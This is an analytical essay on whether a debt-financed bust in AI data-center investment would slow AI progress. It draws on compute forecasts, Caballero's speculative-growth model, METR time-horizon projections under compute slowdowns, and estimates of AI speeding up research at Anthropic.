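| Year | World AI compute at year-end (H100-equivalents) | World spending on AI data centers | Leading developer's revenue | Leading developer's compute bill |
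|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | $270 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| 2025 | 18 million | $400 billion | $14 billion | $16 billion |
| 2026 | 40 million | $600 billion | $45 billion | $40 billion |
| 2027 | 100 million | $1 trillion | $140 billion | $100 billion |

In these figures, the leading developer's revenue covers its compute costs from 2026 on, though the scenario itself gives it only $35 billion of revenue in 2026, which would leave it $5 billion short. But its compute bill in 2027 equals only a tenth of global data center spending that year. Other users' revenue would have to justify most of the rest, and Dean doesn't estimate it.

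Dean does allow for some builders to have less reason to spend. Meta's share of the world's compute falls from 12 to 9 percent because its AI revenue lags, and the combined share of Oracle, CoreWeave and smaller American owners falls from 18 to 9 percent. That group's compute still grows about sixfold in three years. No builder in the forecast defaults or fails to refinance a loan.

The forecast would still roughly hold if a bust hit only this group. If Oracle, CoreWeave and the smaller American owners had bought nothing after 2024, and nobody else had bought their chips, the world would have about 92 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 100 million. Dean expects Microsoft, Google and Amazon to own more than half of the total. The scenario therefore depends much more on whether hyperscalers keep spending than on whether neoclouds can borrow.

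So far, investors have spent more than Dean expected. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while Dean's figures imply only a doubling. Goldman Sachs puts AI investment in 2026 at around $1 trillion, compared with Dean's $600 billion, though the two figures may not count the same things. Revenue is also ahead of the forecast. Dean expected the leading developer to reach annualized revenue of $50 billion by the end of 2026, and Anthropic had reached about $80 billion by the end of October.

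The forecast for 2027 also assumes, less obviously, that the leading developer's revenue triples while it shifts compute from customers to research. The share of its compute that serves customers falls from 28 percent in 2026 to 13 percent in late 2027. By Dean's figures, each H100-equivalent that serves customers brings in about $4.60 an hour in 2026 and $8.90 an hour in 2027. Better software could let each chip do more work, but for revenue per chip to rise, the price of that work would have to fall more slowly than output per chip rises. A price war could leave the company short of cash just as it was moving chips away from paying customers.

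### Forecasts that take the money as given

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* describes a hypothetical American government project that spends as large a share of GDP on compute as the country once spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. It explicitly assumes ample investment and political support in order to study the physical limits. This is a reasonable way to estimate how large a training run could be, but not how likely the investment is. Epoch AI varied its assumptions about investment in a separate forecast of the number of large training runs.

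Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends the projections to 2031 using past growth, supply limits and announced data-center projects. It draws heavily on Dean's forecast, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence. Announced projects are an optimistic guide, given Bernstein's doubts about planned American capacity.

The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040*, a recommended scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. World GDP still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that one reader quoted. An economy growing at that rate, about 70 percent a year, would soon outgrow almost any fixed debt, so debt could do serious harm only before such growth begins.

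Compute matters even more in this plan than in *AI 2027*. One commenter in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario understood most of its progress to come from additional compute, because governments hold back better algorithms. If that reading is right, a long halt in building would remove the main source of progress, and researchers would be less free to compensate with better software.

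### One planner instead of lenders and borrowers

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model in which investment responds to AI progress. More compute lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output, and the economy invests part of the extra output in more compute and research. Users can change the assumptions and simulate the result.

A single "benevolent social planner" makes the investment decisions, dividing output among consumption, compute, other capital, and research on hardware and software. The planner aims to maximize the total value of present and future consumption, giving future consumption less weight.

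For example, suppose a dollar of chips would produce 30 cents of extra output a year for five years, after running costs. If the planner discounts the future at 5 percent a year, that output is worth $1.30 today, so the planner buys the chips. Chips cost more as the planner buys more of them in the same year, because suppliers struggle to expand quickly. The planner stops when another dollar of chips would produce output worth only a dollar today. *GATE* therefore limits investment through supply costs and the returns on AI.

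If the chips produce only 15 cents a year, they are worth 65 cents, and the planner keeps using them but buys fewer next time. A cloud company that had borrowed 80 cents to buy the same chips would owe more than the chips were worth. If returns recovered a year later, the planner could start buying again at once, but the cloud company might have no collateral left to borrow against, even for a good project.

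*GATE* leaves out the damage to lending that Bernanke described, because its planner acts for one representative household, which can't default on a debt to itself.

*GATE* can include some mistaken expectations. In the baseline, the planner has perfect foresight, but users can switch on an add-on in which investors are unsure how much compute it takes to automate work and learn from results. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment. Another add-on covers companies that invest too little in research because others share the benefits. Both add-ons make investment decisions in the model more realistic, but they don't do the same for what happens when investors can't repay.

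*GATE* also leaves out speculative overbuilding, because its planner has perfect foresight. Real investors may build more than such a planner would, as railway investors did in the 1840s, so for a few years a speculative boom could produce more compute than *GATE* projects.

### A boom that has to last long enough

The economist Ricardo Caballero asks whether such a boom could do lasting good even if investors were wrong about its returns. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, builds a model of an economy that can settle at either a low or a high level of capital. It settles where a unit of capital earns just enough to make it worth holding. The cost of holding it is

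q × [δ + ρ / (1 + θqK)]

where K is the amount of capital, δ is the rate at which it wears out and ρ measures how impatient its owners are. The price q is the one at which new investment just replaces what wears out. The important term is θ, the strength of the owners' wish to hold wealth. If θ is above zero, owners save more as they get richer and accept a lower return, so the cost of holding capital falls as K grows.

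The return on capital changes in three stages. At first, each additional machine earns less than the last because there are only so many workers to use it. Once AI becomes worth deploying, it does workers' tasks, so the economy can add the equivalent of workers along with machines, and the return stops falling. Finally, AI reaches a limit set by power, data or companies' ability to use it, and the return falls again.

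Earnings can therefore match the cost of holding capital at three levels. The economy can stay at the lowest or the highest, while the middle one is a tipping point. If the economy starts at the low level and investors price capital correctly, it stays there. A temporary mistake can carry it across:

1. Investors overestimate the return on AI capital, by x percentage points a year.
2. They value installed capital at more than it costs to build, so companies build more. Owners pay for this by consuming less, and interest rates rise.
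3. AI takes over more tasks, which shifts income toward the owners of capital, who save much of it.
4. As the owners' wealth grows, the economy needs less excess optimism to keep moving toward the high level.
5. Returns disappoint, and investors gradually lower their estimate.
6. If capital has already passed the tipping point, its price falls but the economy carries on to the high level. If not, the price crashes and capital wears away until the economy is back at the low level.

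In Caballero's model, the boom lasts only if AI deployment begins before investors lose too much of their optimism. Their overestimate shrinks over time as x₀ / (1 + ht), where x₀ is the original overestimate, t is time in years and h is how fast they learn at first. Suppose they start out 6 percentage points too optimistic, and the boom needs at least 3 points to continue until deployment begins. They stay optimistic enough for two years if h is 0.5, but for only six months if h is 2. Once deployment begins, each new unit of capital reduces the optimism needed, so the boom gets harder to stop.

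Wages in this model never fall below their starting level, even if the boom fails, in which case the owners take the losses. If the boom succeeds, workers earn more, though their share of total income is smaller.

Caballero's numbers are illustrative, so they can't be used to tell whether a tipping point exists or whether AI spending in 2026 is near one. If θ is zero, the economy almost always has only one resting point, and a boom has no permanent effect. The model is most useful for separating whether the technology works, whether share prices will last, and whether the capital will remain, which people often treat as one question.

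### What debt would change

In Caballero's model, capital owners pay for the boom by consuming less, and nobody has to sell capital to repay a loan. This fits hyperscalers fairly well, since they still pay for most of their building from operating cash flow, but it fits neoclouds badly.

Borrowing could help the economy reach the tipping point. An investor with $10 billion who can borrow another $40 billion can fund five times as much building during a single year of optimism. But debt could also end the boom sooner. Lenders gain little if a company does very well and lose heavily if it fails, so they may stop lending while shareholders are still optimistic. CoreWeave's bondholders demanded much higher yields in autumn 2026 even though its revenue was rising.

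Debt also makes a late correction more dangerous. In Caballero's model, a fall in prices after the tipping point does no permanent harm, because the lower price still supports enough investment. With debt, the same fall could wipe out the owners' stake, and they might be unable to pay for replacements. In the earlier example of a stock of 100 units of compute at the end of 2026, if building stopped completely, 98 units would remain after one year and 84 after three. If the tipping point were at 90 units, the economy could pass it and then fall back below it. Actual capital also includes buildings and ordinary machines, which last longer.

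Caballero opens with John Maynard Keynes's 1931 remark that the construction of 1925 to 1929 had enormously enriched the world. Many of the buildings outlasted the crash, but at the time of the remark, American banks and debtors were failing in large numbers and output was still falling.

### The years when a bust would matter most

A bust would do the most harm to AI progress if it came before AI could either earn enough revenue to pay for new compute or do so much of the research that progress would continue even if compute grew slowly.

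AI revenue doesn't yet come close to covering current investment. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $130 billion in autumn 2026. If both spent 58% of revenue on compute, as Anthropic did, they would spend about $75 billion a year, less than a tenth of the roughly $1 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects companies to invest in AI in 2026. Google, Microsoft, Meta and many others also earn money from AI, but builders still rely heavily on their older businesses and on investors who expect AI revenue to grow.

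That reliance on investors is fairly new for the largest builders. Dean estimates that the world spent $110 billion on AI data centers in 2023. The four hyperscalers spent almost twice that on all their capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and the cash from their operations no longer covered it. A bust would do the most damage in the years between 2023, when they had plenty of cash to keep building, and the point when AI revenue catches up with their spending.

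Research done by AI may not remove the need for more compute either. In *AI 2027*, automated programmers make algorithms improve four times as fast from March 2027, but they still need compute to test their ideas. Dean expects the leading developer to use about 240,000 H100-equivalents for experiments in 2026 and more than 5 million in late 2027, about 22 times as many. The company would get the extra chips partly by moving them from other work and partly by gaining access to new ones, whose supply would stop in a bust.

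The company could rent more of the existing chips instead. Dean expects it to use 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2027, well below the 40 million that would exist worldwide at the end of 2026. If a bust made other users give up their chips, a developer with cash could probably rent many of them cheaply. It would be harder to find millions of them close enough together for a large training run, and a developer that relied on investors might have no cash.

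### Could takeoff be over before the loans fall due?

Someone who expects AI to progress as fast as in *AI 2027* could reply that the debts fall due too late to matter. Private-credit loans to AI companies last 4.7 years on average, so most of those made in 2026 would mature around 2031. If superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, the world will have changed completely by 2031. Much of the compute needed for superintelligence is already running or on order.

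This is a good reply if takeoff is that fast, but CoreWeave and Nebius both have large debts due by the end of 2027, and lenders can refuse new loans long before old ones mature. Still, hyperscalers could probably keep building for a year even if several neoclouds failed.

A bust could come just before a fast takeoff, because lenders may not know how close developers are to automating AI research and a large share of office work. A related argument holds that the two are unlikely to come together, since developers that close should have fast-growing revenue and investors should want to lend to them. But in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its strongest model secret in early 2027, and only a small group of staff and officials, along with Chinese spies, knows everything it can do. Bondholders would see the enormous spending without knowing the reason for it, and could lose confidence a few months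 before the breakthrough that would have repaid them.

The reply also depends heavily on dates that AI 2027 treats as uncertain. When it was published, AI 2027 gave 2027 as the most likely single year, but its authors' median forecasts were later. It also said that the progress it describes during 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long. At that pace, the progress would last until the end of 2031. Most loans made in 2026 would have fallen due by then, and many of the three-year contracts that customers signed in 2026 would have ended in 2029.

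In *AI 2040*, the loans would fall due before takeoff is over. Even without government action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, after many of today's contracts have ended. With the delay that *AI 2040* recommends, builders would have to replace their chips two or three times before 2040, and many would need new loans each time. A financial bust in those years could also slow AI down, but unlike the agreement that *AI 2040* recommends, it would not give governments a new way to supervise the remaining compute.

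## How much a fall in investment would slow AI progress

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, AI's time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect this trend. In its model, the time horizon takes 14 months to double if research compute grows at half its former rate.

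Research compute is what a developer uses to train models and run experiments. It excludes compute used to serve customers, so it can grow faster or slower than the total stock of compute.

### From compute to longer tasks

The model has two equations. In one, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and on a multiplier A for the quality of the algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

If better algorithms let a developer get the same result from half the compute, A has doubled. The other equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

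dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ is how much extra experiments speed up discovery. A positive β means ideas get harder to find, so each further 10 percent improvement takes more experiments than the last. Algorithms can keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if E keeps growing. In the long run, they improve at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

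Growth in research compute therefore raises the time horizon twice, through larger training runs and through better algorithms. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, the result is

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

The time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so c, the ratio of the first rate to the second, has to be constant. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so going from fourfold to twofold growth a year halves the rate. If compute grows fourfold a year and the time horizon doubles every seven months, c is about 0.86.

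Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that use nearly the same algorithms. If c is constant, a given percentage increase in training compute should always raise the time horizon by the same percentage in both families. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). The largest models fell somewhat short of the fitted trend, possibly because Meta trained large and small Llama models on the same data, which is an inefficient way to use extra compute. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

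This is decent evidence about training compute, though it comes from only two model families, and the Qwen time horizons are estimated from benchmark scores. It doesn't show whether experiments drive better algorithms, because the test holds algorithms fixed.

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They estimate that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend implies. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

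Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens in the slow years. Suppose compute grows at the old rate for two more years and at half that rate afterward. A milestone that was two years away arrives on time, one that was four years away arrives two years late, and one that was six years away arrives four years late. The delays are longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns, and there are hints of this in the largest Llama and Qwen models. With diminishing returns, the ability to do one-week tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

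These delays come from a company's plans for continued growth, without a bust. The dates are probably outdated, because progress has sped up since 2025.

### Two bad years

Suppose a developer's research compute has been growing fourfold a year, about as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute. A bust then disrupts this growth for two years before it returns to the same rate.

| During the two years | Research compute at the end | Time horizon at the end | Lasting delay |
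|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold growth continues | 16 times | 11 times | None |
| Research compute doesn't grow | Unchanged | Unchanged | 2 years |
| Research compute doubles each year | 4 times | 3.3 times | 1 year |
| Total compute doesn't grow, but the developer moves chips from customers to research | 1.25 times | 1.2 times | About 1 year and 10 months |

In the last row, the developer starts with two-thirds of its compute in research and one-third serving customers, close to Anthropic's split in the first half of 2026. When customer demand falls by half, a sixth of the total becomes available for research. That raises research compute by a quarter, equal to only two months of growth at the old pace. Even if the developer stopped serving customers, it would gain less than four months of growth and lose all its revenue from them.

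A company that uses most of its chips to serve customers can move more of them to other work. But it can do this only once, while a slump may last for years.

### Frozen compute and shrinking compute

Two years without growth in compute would at first slow progress a little less than the table suggests, because the proportional rule describes the long run, when compute is still growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers could still run as many experiments as before, and algorithms would keep improving, though more and more slowly.

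Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If λ is 1, algorithms would improve about 3.5-fold over two years of frozen compute, compared with 14-fold at the normal pace. AI would be about a year and a half behind when the freeze ended. The delay would gradually grow to the full two years, because renewed growth in compute would have quickly produced the improvements made during the freeze anyway.

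The rule fails if research compute shrinks, because it would then predict a shorter time horizon even though developers keep their algorithms and trained models. Suppose research compute falls by half and stays there. With the same values, algorithms would take about a year and a half to become twice as efficient. Until then, a new model would be no better than the last one trained before the cut, unless the developer gave training a larger share of its chips.

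The world's stock of compute would shrink slowly even if nobody added to it, since most chips are new, but a single developer's compute could shrink much faster. OpenAI relies on investors to cover about half of its costs. If they stopped funding it and the company cut all its spending in proportion, it would lose about half its compute within a year, while the world as a whole would lose almost none.

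### Cheap chips for the survivors

A developer that still had money could rent the chips that such a company gave up, probably at a low price.

If rents halve and a developer's budget stays the same, the developer can rent twice as much compute, which equals half a year of growth at a fourfold annual rate. If the budget also halves, the developer can rent as much as before, so a fall in rents can offset an equal percentage fall in research funding.

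Lower rents help a developer only with compute that it rents at market prices. Anthropic would gain little on its long-term commitments until it renegotiated them or they expired. A smaller developer with cash and few commitments would gain more.

The amount of compute the leading developers could gain together is also limited. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta probably used less than half between them. If one of them went from an eighth of the world's compute to half, its compute would grow fourfold, as much as in a normal year. But if the five together went from just under half of the world's compute to all of it, their compute would only slightly more than double, and they would have to take every chip from everyone else, including the cloud customers whose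 payments keep some of the chips' owners in business.

Cheap rented chips would probably help experiments more than large training runs, because researchers can spread small experiments across many data centers.

### Can AI researchers make up for missing chips?

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left researchers out of their equation for algorithmic progress, which depends only on compute. They say this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. They expect their forecasts to hold only while compute remains the main bottleneck.

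Evidence from Anthropic challenges that assumption. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

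The exact speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check why METR attributes so much of the speed-up to AI.

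Some people think growth in the compute for Anthropic's experiments must have sped up, because progress can speed up only when growth in research compute does. Others think research labor matters more than it does in the model.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks AI has made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. The reasoning goes as follows:

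1. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms. If only algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for doubt about the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Better algorithms come from both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments is unchanged, labor has to rise by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
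3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase may be about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about 12 times. That fits Cotra's estimate, but people are often poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes more of the acceleration to chips. When researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong reason to give them more compute for testing. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labor and compute grew by the same factor, compute accounts for 45 percent of their combined contribution, and AI's part of the acceleration falls from 80 to 44 percent. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle how much compute contributed, because a company can expand its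 experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs.

But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives instead of measuring it. Chips were scarce and expensive for most of 2026, so Anthropic may have expanded its experiments less than its researchers' productivity alone would justify. In that case, AI's share would be more than 44 percent.

This dispute greatly affects how much a bust would slow AI progress. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which human researchers contribute two-thirds of the effort behind better algorithms. Adding researchers changed little because OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent without researchers. The result changes if AI makes research labor grow much faster. The table applies their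 numbers and sets the pace at 100 when compute grows fourfold a year and labor 1.6-fold.

| Yearly growth of research labor, human and AI | Pace if compute grows fourfold | Pace if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 100 | 14 |
| 3-fold | 119 | 33 |
| 10-fold | 155 | 69 |

If labor grew tenfold every year, AI would keep progressing at more than two-thirds of the old pace without any growth in compute. A single tenfold jump would not be enough, because the result in the bottom row depends on labor growing tenfold again each year.

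Labor is unlikely to grow that fast in a bust, since AIs that do research also run on GPUs. Epoch AI found that efficiency improves 1.8-fold a year, so the number of these AIs on a fixed stock of chips would grow only at that rate. Each could also get better at research by an unknown amount, which might matter more than their number.

The formula may also overstate how well researchers can substitute for compute, since it implies that enough clever researchers could replace any amount of missing compute. Some ideas work only at large scale, and only a large experiment can show whether they do. Epoch AI reports evidence that much of the measured progress in software comes from a few changes that help more as training compute grows. If so, those changes would be less useful to a developer whose training runs had stopped growing. But Epoch AI also suggests that most software progress might come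 from better data, which may depend less on the size of training runs.

Estimates of software progress are too rough to determine how much a fall in investment would slow AI progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimate software progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Anthropic's acceleration also can't show how much a fall in investment would slow progress, because the company's compute spending was growing quickly at the time. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That is good evidence about a company that keeps getting more chips, but a bust would remove the growth in compute that may have kept bottlenecks from appearing.

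The assumption that only compute matters therefore looks too strong by late 2026, and a two-year freeze would probably delay AI by less than two years. The delay would still be large unless AI labor could keep growing very fast while the stock of chips stayed nearly fixed.

### When the slowdown would begin

A stock-market crash alone might barely slow AI. Todd (2024) pointed out in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* that Nvidia's share price had fallen by at least half in 2018, 2020 and 2022. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's research compute still grew at a roughly steady rate from 2018 to 2025. But OpenAI's needs were tiny then compared with what its backers could afford, and they no longer are.

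A reader replied to Todd that a burst bubble would slow AI much more than the dot-com bust slowed internet technology. AI progress depends on rapid growth in compute and in the number of researchers, and both depend on rapid growth in investment. The reader also feared a feedback loop in which lower investment slows AI progress and slower progress discourages investors.

Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI progress a lot. But spending can hold up when shares fall, because hyperscalers have steady income from other businesses. Past investment has also already secured future growth, so the effects of a cut might take a couple of years to appear, and new advances might bring investors back by then. The reader was persuaded that the feedback loop was less likely. Todd conceded, though, that debt now funded much more of the building and that hyperscalers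 were spending far more relative to their revenue.

Rapid revenue growth could also break the loop. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. Growth has since been uneven, most obviously at OpenAI. In August 2026, Epoch AI used Anthropic as a test case in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Credit tightened soon afterward, but mostly for weaker borrowers than Anthropic's main suppliers.

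How long past spending would protect AI progress from a fall in investment depends on lead times, the delays between starting projects and using them. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated these delays for different levels of investment by a single developer.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
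| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to a project's lead time. Epoch AI expected these longer lead times to slow growth even without a bust, because investors would want to see returns on one project before paying for another ten times as large. A developer would then have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2035 instead of 2030. For OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth in 2025, that would mean its stock grew about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold.

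Investors have not waited that long so far, and large technology companies made their $3 trillion of commitments long before they could know what their current projects would earn. Builders can also work faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data center in 122 days. Projects of that size typically took one to two years. Epoch AI thought the extra delay might be only half its best guess. But the more investors commit before seeing returns, the more they can lose at once if returns disappoint.

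Long lead times would soften the early effects of a bust but make the slowdown last longer. If investors lost confidence in early 2027, builders could still finish many data centers already under construction, and research compute might keep growing into 2028. Chip purchases are less protected than buildings because companies order chips later and can sometimes cancel the orders.

The recovery would be slow for the same reason. Suppose a chip maker planned to start building a factory in 2027 but postponed it until 2029 because orders had fallen sharply. With a lead time of four to five years, the factory would open in 2033 or 2034 instead of 2031 or 2032. Developers might not notice at first, because existing factories would have spare capacity. Once demand outgrew that capacity, developers could be short of chips for two years, no matter how much investors were willing to spend by then.
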